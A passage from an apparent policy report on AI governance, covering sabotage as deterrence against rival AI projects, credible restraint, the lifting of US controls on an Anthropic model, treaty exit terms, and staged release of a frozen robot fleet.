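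Sabotage has a practical advantage over a treaty because it doesn't need the target's consent. But the trigger is only a rival's belief that a project is dangerous, and two governments may judge the same data centre very differently. The legal case for sabotage is also weak. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. A rival's training run is not an armed attack, and the Council is unlikely to act against it when the rival has a veto.

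Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that such a belief could start a war even if it was wrong. Whether AI could ever give one country decisive power over all the others is very uncertain, but a government that feared for its survival might strike first anyway. They suggest that the United States could lower this risk by showing convincingly that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' existence. They admit that such a promise is hard to make credible, because a future president might want different things and a country with overwhelming power would gain far more by breaking its word than it would lose in reputation. They present restraint as one option to weigh against others, and a partly believable promise might be enough if the rival was already unsure of the danger.

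Deterrence by sabotage looks worse for robots than for data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites for data centres, but a country can't keep its robots far from the people they serve. Disabling a rival's robots could cut off food and medical care, and the rival might treat it as an attack on its population. A government might also hesitate to threaten sabotage if its own people depended on robots with the same weaknesses.

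### Lifting a restriction

Companies and governments will accept a restriction more readily if they know what would end it. The June letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern, so the company couldn't know what would satisfy the government. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. He reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described the order as part of an ad hoc regulatory regime.

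International limits have the same gap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None set out criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly covered countries that wanted to leave early.

Finke judges possible conditions by whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. These aims conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the waiting time preparing to race, and the danger might be no smaller when the date arrived. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter. Finke recommends combining the two.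 A new organisation would spend a fixed period working out the conditions for safe development, and governments could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a large data centre. A longer wait could let an outsider catch up before the members were free to respond. The same reasoning would give about six months for a limit on robots, since a Chinese firm needs at least that long to build a new factory. Both periods would have to be shorter if robots began to build faster than people do.

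A regulator that restricts a single fleet could set the terms for lifting the restriction in the original order. Suppose it froze 100,000 robots after a suspicious update. The supplier would first have to identify the cause and show an independent tester that the repair worked. It could then restart 1,000 robots for two weeks, 10,000 for another two, and the rest if nothing went wrong. The order should also expire after, say, 90 days unless the regulator renewed it and explained why, so that a mistaken alarm couldn't keep the robots idle indefinitely.
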